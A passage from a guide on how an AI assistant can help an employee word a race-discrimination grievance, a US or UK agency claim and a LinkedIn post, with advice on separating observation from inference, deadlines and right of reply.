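| What exactly did Cole say, and what were you discussing? | "We need someone who fits the client's image", while they discussed who would present to the client | Yes |
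| How do you know that Cole made the choice? | He wrote "I have decided to appoint another candidate" in his email of 19 November | Yes |
| Who else heard the remark? | Nobody, but she texted it to her sister that evening | No |
| Which promotions did the coworker mean, and may you repeat the comment? | The coworker gave no examples, and agrees to HR or an agency hearing the comment but not to its going online | No |
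| Did you meet the requirements for the job, and what documents do you have? | She thinks so, and will look for the advertisement | No, but she should check before sending anything |
| What do you want to happen? | A review by somebody other than Cole | No |

Dates come first because a deadline may be only days away. The third question matters because the draft would accuse the wrong person if a panel had made the choice.

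The assistant can mark the other gaps with square brackets. American rules allow a complainant to file an incomplete charge. Under the federal regulation in FindLaw's *Contents of charge; amendment of charge*, a written statement is enough if it identifies the parties and describes in general terms what happened. The complainant can clarify or expand it later, and the additions count from the date the agency received the original. If Dana's deadline were close, she would do better to file four accurate sentences than to wait until she finds the job advertisement.

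### Rewriting "Cole blocks Black staff"

Dana's claim that Cole blocks Black staff combines something she saw, something she heard from a coworker and something she concluded. In the grievance, each gets its own sentence:

- **What Dana saw:** "Mr Cole chose a white colleague who has worked here for two years."
- **What the coworker said:** "A coworker told me that Mr Cole 'never promotes people like us'."
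- **What Dana concludes:** "I believe that Mr Cole turned me down because of my race."

The last sentence accuses Cole of discrimination outright. It is narrower than Dana's version only because it covers one decision, the only one she knows about. Her suspicion about other Black staff becomes a request that the firm check whom Cole has promoted.

Cole's remark needs just as much care. Each of these versions looks like a light edit of the one before:

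1. He said, "We need someone who fits the client's image."
2. He said I didn't fit the client's image.
3. He told me I didn't look right for the client.
4. He told me the client wanted a white team lead.

Only the first reports what Cole said. The second applies a general remark to Dana, the third turns "image" into looks, and the fourth adds race. Dana may believe he meant the fourth, and she may be right. But if she puts it in a grievance, Cole can truthfully reply that he never said it. The assistant should quote his words exactly and put her interpretation in a separate sentence, such as "I took 'image' to mean race."

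The phrase "a less qualified colleague" has a similar problem. Dana knows how long the colleague has been at the firm but not what the colleague did before, so the draft refers to "four years' less service here" instead.

Adding "allegedly" doesn't solve any of this. "Cole allegedly blocks Black staff" still gives readers the idea that he does, without telling them who says so. They might imagine several complainants or an official investigation, when only Dana is making the claim. The word also gives her little legal protection, since courts in England and the United States generally hold people responsible for defamatory claims they repeat.

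The code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists in the United States has a better rule. It asks journalists to identify their sources clearly so that the public can judge their reliability. Dana can apply this by replacing "allegedly" with who made the claim and how they know. If she can't supply those details, she should drop the claim. She also shouldn't write that Cole "allegedly" made the remark about the client's image, because she heard it herself and the word makes her sound unsure.

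### The grievance to her employer

According to Acas' *Step 2*, a grievance letter should include what the problem is, any evidence, and what the employee wants the employer to do. Acas advises employees to be specific and realistic. In its example, someone underpaid because of a one-off payroll mistake can expect the firm to correct the payment, but not to dismiss the payroll staff. Acas' *Grievance letter template* is only a few sentences long, and Dana's letter can follow it closely:

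> 24 November 2026
>
> Dear [head of HR],
>
> I am writing to raise a formal grievance about race discrimination in the choice of our new team lead.
>
> I am Black and have worked here as an analyst for six years. On 12 November Robert Cole interviewed me for the post. While we were discussing who would present to the client, he said, "We need someone who fits the client's image." We were alone. I texted the remark to my sister that evening and can show you the message.
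>
> On 19 November Mr Cole emailed me to say he had decided to appoint another candidate. He chose a white colleague who has worked here for two years.
>
> I believe that Mr Cole turned me down because of my race. I base this on his remark and on his choice of someone with four years' less service here. I have not seen our interview scores, and I do not know what my colleague did before joining the firm.
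>
> A coworker told me that Mr Cole "never promotes people like us". I cannot confirm that myself, so please check whom he has promoted and turned down.
>
> I would like somebody who does not report to Mr Cole to investigate, show me the selection criteria and my scores, and reconsider the decision if race played any part in it.
>
> Please let me know when we can meet. I would like [name] to come with me.
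>
> Yours sincerely,
> Dana [surname]

The letter fits on a page and cites no statutes. Nor does it demand Cole's dismissal, which nobody could justify before an investigation.

The assistant shouldn't soften the opening line to "concerns about the fairness of the process". Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016), an employee who complains internally doesn't have to use the word "discrimination" to be protected from retaliation, but the employer must reasonably be able to understand that she is complaining about discrimination. If Dana's letter mentioned only unfairness, the firm could later claim it didn't know the complaint was about race.

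### The core of an agency or tribunal claim

According to the EEOC's *How to File a Charge of Employment Discrimination*, someone who files a charge by letter should give contact details for both sides and the number of employees, if known. The letter should also briefly describe what happened, when, and why the person believes it was discrimination. The agency can't investigate unless the person signs the letter.

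During an investigation, the EEOC can ask for a more structured statement. The regulation in FindLaw's *Investigative authority* lists each harm and its date, the act that the complainant says was unlawful, and the facts behind the belief that it was discriminatory. That order also works well for a first draft:

> 1. On 19 November 2026 [firm] refused to promote me to team lead.
> 2. Robert Cole, who interviewed me, made the decision. He told me so in an email that day.
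> 3. I believe the firm refused to promote me because I am Black. My reasons are:
>    - I had worked at the firm as an analyst for six years. [I met the requirements in the job advertisement.]
>    - On 12 November, while we discussed who would present to the client, Mr Cole told me, "We need someone who fits the client's image." We were alone. I have a text message I sent that evening quoting him.
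>    - Mr Cole chose a white colleague who had worked at the firm for two years.
> 4. A coworker told me that Mr Cole "never promotes people like us". I do not know which decisions the coworker had in mind.
> 5. The firm holds the interview scores, the selection criteria and its records of earlier promotions. I have not seen them.

This version directs the main accusation at the firm, because a charge is filed against the employer. It leaves out Dana's disappointment and her request for a review. The bracketed sentence stays in brackets until she has checked the advertisement. The same facts could go into a British tribunal claim.

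The remark also belongs near the top because the EEOC is now more likely to pursue claims based on comments or decisions that suggest intent, according to Mondaq's *What Employees Should Know About Recent Developments At The EEOC*. The priorities the article lists for the agency's chair, such as discrimination related to diversity programmes, don't obviously include a case like Dana's. She should still file a charge if she might sue for race discrimination, because Title VII requires one before she can go to court.

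In the United States, Dana generally has 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 if a state or local agency enforces a law against the same kind of discrimination. In Alabama, for example, the EEOC gives people 180 days. Counting from 19 November 2026, 180 days end on 18 May 2027 and 300 days end on 15 September 2027. According to the EEOC's *Time Limits For Filing A Charge*, an internal grievance doesn't usually extend the deadline, but she can pursue the grievance and the charge at the same time.

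Britain changed its time limits for claims on 1 October 2026. According to Acas, people now have six months minus a day for most claims about events on or after that date, and usually three months minus a day for earlier events. They have to notify Acas within that time, before they claim. Dana's limit would run out on 18 May 2027, the same day as the shorter American one. If Cole had rejected her on 30 September, she would have had until 29 December 2026.

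Cole may have made his decision a few days before he told her, so it would be safer for her to count from the interview instead. That would give her a target of 11 May in either country, at least where the American limit is 180 days.

Raising a grievance in Britain doesn't pause the deadline for a tribunal claim either. The government's guide, *Make a claim to an employment tribunal*, warns that people may lose the right to claim even if they missed the deadline because they were trying to resolve the dispute directly. Notifying Acas in time does pause it, while a conciliator tries to help the two sides agree. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), conciliation can now last up to 12 weeks, and the claimant then has another month to file. The firm adds that some regions are already scheduling final hearings as late as 2030. Dana should therefore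 save her text message now and write down what she remembers.

### The public post

Nobody checks a LinkedIn post before it goes up, so Dana has to do some of the checking herself. Journalism codes don't bind her, but they are a useful guide. *Section 3 Accuracy* of the BBC's editorial guidelines tells programme makers to use first-hand sources where possible and to corroborate contributors' allegations. Dana is a first-hand source for Cole's remark. Her coworker is closer to a contributor and has given no examples to corroborate. The post therefore leaves out the coworker's comment, which also respects the coworker's wishes.

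Under the SPJ's code, journalists should also make a real effort to get a response from the people they accuse. The SPJ is revising the code, and its ethics committee aimed to send the board its recommendations by the end of 2026, according to Phoenix SPJ's *SPJ to review its nearly 100-year-old Code of Ethics* (2025). The BBC's *Guidance* on the right of reply treats that right as a matter of fairness and a way to check facts. The guidance doesn't require a particular format, so an interview, a written statement or a phone call can be enough.

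Dana could therefore send HR a short message and ask them to forward it to Cole:

> I plan to post publicly about my application for team lead. I will say that Mr Cole told me, "We need someone who fits the client's image," and then chose a white colleague with two years' service here. I will also say that I believe he turned me down because of my race. Please tell me by 2 December what he meant and why he chose my colleague. I will include your answer or a fair summary of it.

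She shouldn't combine this with a demand for money or a promotion, or the firm could call it a threat. If she is afraid to contact the firm, she can post without asking for its side, but she should tell readers that she hasn't asked.

She also has to decide whom to name. Naming Cole might encourage others he turned down to come forward, but if she is wrong, people could find the accusation for years by searching for his name.

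Naming only the firm makes more sense on her present evidence. The firm can investigate and release the scores, and it would have to answer a charge. People who work there will probably guess that she means Cole, so leaving out his name reduces but doesn't eliminate the harm to him and the legal risk to her. Some readers may also wrongly suspect another manager.

Leaving out both Cole's name and the firm's protects Cole best, but readers could still identify the firm from Dana's LinkedIn profile. It would also make it harder for other applicants to recognise the firm and contact her. This version suits someone who mainly wants to discuss how companies use words like "image", especially if they are writing a few years later and from a different job.

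The assistant's draft names only the firm:

> I'm Black, and I've been an analyst at [firm] for six years. Last month I applied to lead my team. In the interview, the manager told me, "We need someone who fits the client's image." A week later he gave the job to a white colleague who had been here for two years. I believe he turned me down because of my race. I haven't seen the interview scores, and I don't know everything my colleague did before coming here. I'd like the manager to explain what image he had in mind, and why six years of my work didn't fit it. On 25 November I asked the firm for its side. [By 2 December it had not replied. / It replied: "…"] If someone at [firm] has told you something similar, please message me privately.

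Dana accuses the manager of race discrimination in the post's third paragraph, so the post is clearly not a neutral summary. If she still wants to name Cole, she can replace "the manager" with "Robert Cole" in the second paragraph. The rest of the post can stay the same because none of it depends on his being anonymous.

The assistant should tell her that it left out his name, the coworker's comment and the claim that he blocks Black staff. The post should state the gaps in her evidence, while the assistant's message to her should include advice about deadlines, the risk of retaliation and the chance that HR will ask who the coworker is.

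The EEOC accepts that even critical letters to customers can be protected from retaliation. But whether a particular post is reasonable depends on the facts, so Dana may want a lawyer to read hers before she publishes it.

### Four follow-up requests

Suppose Dana likes the post but insists on the word "racist". The assistant could first suggest "I think that decision was racist", placed right after the remark and the outcome so that readers can see what she is judging. "Robert Cole is a racist" is a claim about his whole character, which he can answer by having friends vouch for him, without explaining the remark.

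The assistant should make that point once and leave the choice to her. If she still wants to call Cole himself a racist, it can write "I think Robert Cole is a racist" next to the facts she relies on, since the opinion is hers and she will sign it. It shouldn't write "he blocks Black staff", however often she asks, because that is a factual claim about other people's applications. The label would add nothing to the agency claim, since the EEOC wants acts, dates and reasons.

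Dana might instead say that one remark looks thin and ask the assistant to add a few more incidents. It should refuse to invent any, but it can help her remember by asking, "Has Cole said anything else about clients or image?" It should avoid asking, "Did he ever comment on your hair?", because that suggests an answer, which a user who wants a stronger case might adopt. For each incident she recalls, the assistant should ask when and where it happened and what anyone said.

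Invented detail can also be as small as a plural. "Remarks about image", "colleagues have told me" and "on several occasions" each add events that Dana never reported. "He smirked" adds an expression she never described. None of these looks false when she skims the draft, so the assistant should check for them itself.

It should tell her separately that a false detail could damage the true part of her case. The EEOC expects whoever decides a case to consider false statements when judging credibility. If Dana wants more evidence, she can ask her coworkers about their own applications. The EEOC treats that as protected if she does it reasonably, but not if she badgers someone junior for a witness statement.

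Next, suppose Dana uploads an email that Cole sent to another manager on 17 November and copied to her by mistake. He wrote, "The client will want someone who looks more like them." This is much better evidence than the interview remark. The grievance and the agency claim should quote it exactly, with the date and the recipient, and Dana should attach the whole thread. The new sentence could read:

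> On 17 November Mr Cole wrote to [name], "The client will want someone who looks more like them." Two days later he told me he had chosen a white colleague.

If Dana knows that the client's team is all white, the draft should include that too, because it helps explain what "like them" means. But the email is about one appointment, so it still doesn't show that Cole blocks Black staff in general.

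The assistant can't be sure the email is genuine. It should ask Dana to keep the original unedited. It should also ask how she got it, because she could lose the job and face legal trouble if she opened somebody else's mailbox. Before she posts the email on LinkedIn, she needs advice about confidentiality, and she should at least remove the client's name.

The last email weakens her case. On 2 November HR told all the applicants that the team lead must have managed staff for at least a year. Dana never has, and she now learns that the colleague ran a team of ten at a previous firm. She asks the assistant to use the email only to confirm the dates.

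The assistant should first tell her plainly that the email gives the firm a lawful reason for choosing someone else. The EEOC gives a similar example of a woman who complains that she was turned down for an accounting job because of her sex. She knew the job required a professional licence, which she lacked and the man who was hired had. The EEOC concludes that her complaint is not protected opposition, because she didn't reasonably believe the rejection was discriminatory.

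Dana's case isn't identical, because she also has Cole's remark. An employer can apply a genuine requirement and still discriminate. The assistant should ask whether Cole has waived the requirement for anyone else, and why he interviewed her if she couldn't get the job. It should delete the bracketed sentence in the agency claim and add the new fact to the grievance:

> HR told applicants that the post required a year's experience of managing staff, which I do not have. Mr Cole interviewed me anyway. Please check whether he has applied this requirement to every candidate, including in earlier rounds.

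Dana also needs to change the paragraph about her belief. She can no longer say that she doesn't know what the colleague did before, and she should keep "I believe that Mr Cole turned me down because of my race" only if she still believes it. Otherwise, she could write "I am concerned that race played a part."

The assistant should decline to write a LinkedIn post that compares six years' service with two but leaves out the requirement. Before she found the email, Dana could honestly tell readers that she didn't know the colleague's history, but leaving out the requirement now would mislead them about the main fact in the post. She could still publish the remark along with the requirement and ask what Cole meant, though it might be better to wait for the firm's answer.

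### Whether careful wording costs Dana too much

Telling people who have been wronged to choose their words carefully can be a way of silencing them. Critics call this tone policing, which means objecting to how someone complains instead of dealing with the complaint. Standard advice can come close to it. *Complaint about a problem at work*, a checklist from the British charity Citizens Advice, tells employees to explain how they felt but avoid emotive language. A Black woman who reads that may reasonably suspect people will accept her complaint only if she doesn't sound angry.

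The changes to Dana's drafts concern evidence, so she can be as angry as she likes. "Mr Cole has shown a regrettable reluctance to advance Black colleagues" is calm but as unsupported as "Cole blocks Black staff". "I'm furious. I gave this firm six years, and he talked to me about image" is angry, but Dana knows all of it first-hand, including how she felt, so the assistant should keep it if she wants it. The assistant can mention that an investigator might respond better to a calmer letter, but she can ignore that tactical advice.

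The worry that careful wording weakens Dana's case is more justified. The firm's lawyer could quote "I have not seen our interview scores" back at her, and a lawyer acting for her might leave the sentence out. In the grievance it does her little harm, because it leads to a request for the scores and the firm already knows she hasn't seen them. In the LinkedIn post it may well lose her some sympathy. I'd keep it there anyway, since Cole has no investigator to point out the gap for him.

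Too much caution would hurt Dana as well. A 2024 version of the same Citizens Advice checklist warns employees against "allegations or accusations you cannot prove". If Dana followed that strictly, she could never complain about Cole's motive, because the firm holds most of the evidence. The EEOC's test of reasonable belief is more realistic. It protects, for example, a woman who complains of sex discrimination after her supervisor promotes an apparently less qualified man over her.

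The assistant should therefore use "I believe" once, for the claim about Cole's motive, and leave it out of the sentences that report what Dana saw and heard. "I felt that the remark may have been somewhat inappropriate" would be a bad edit, because she heard the remark and has no reason to sound doubtful about it.
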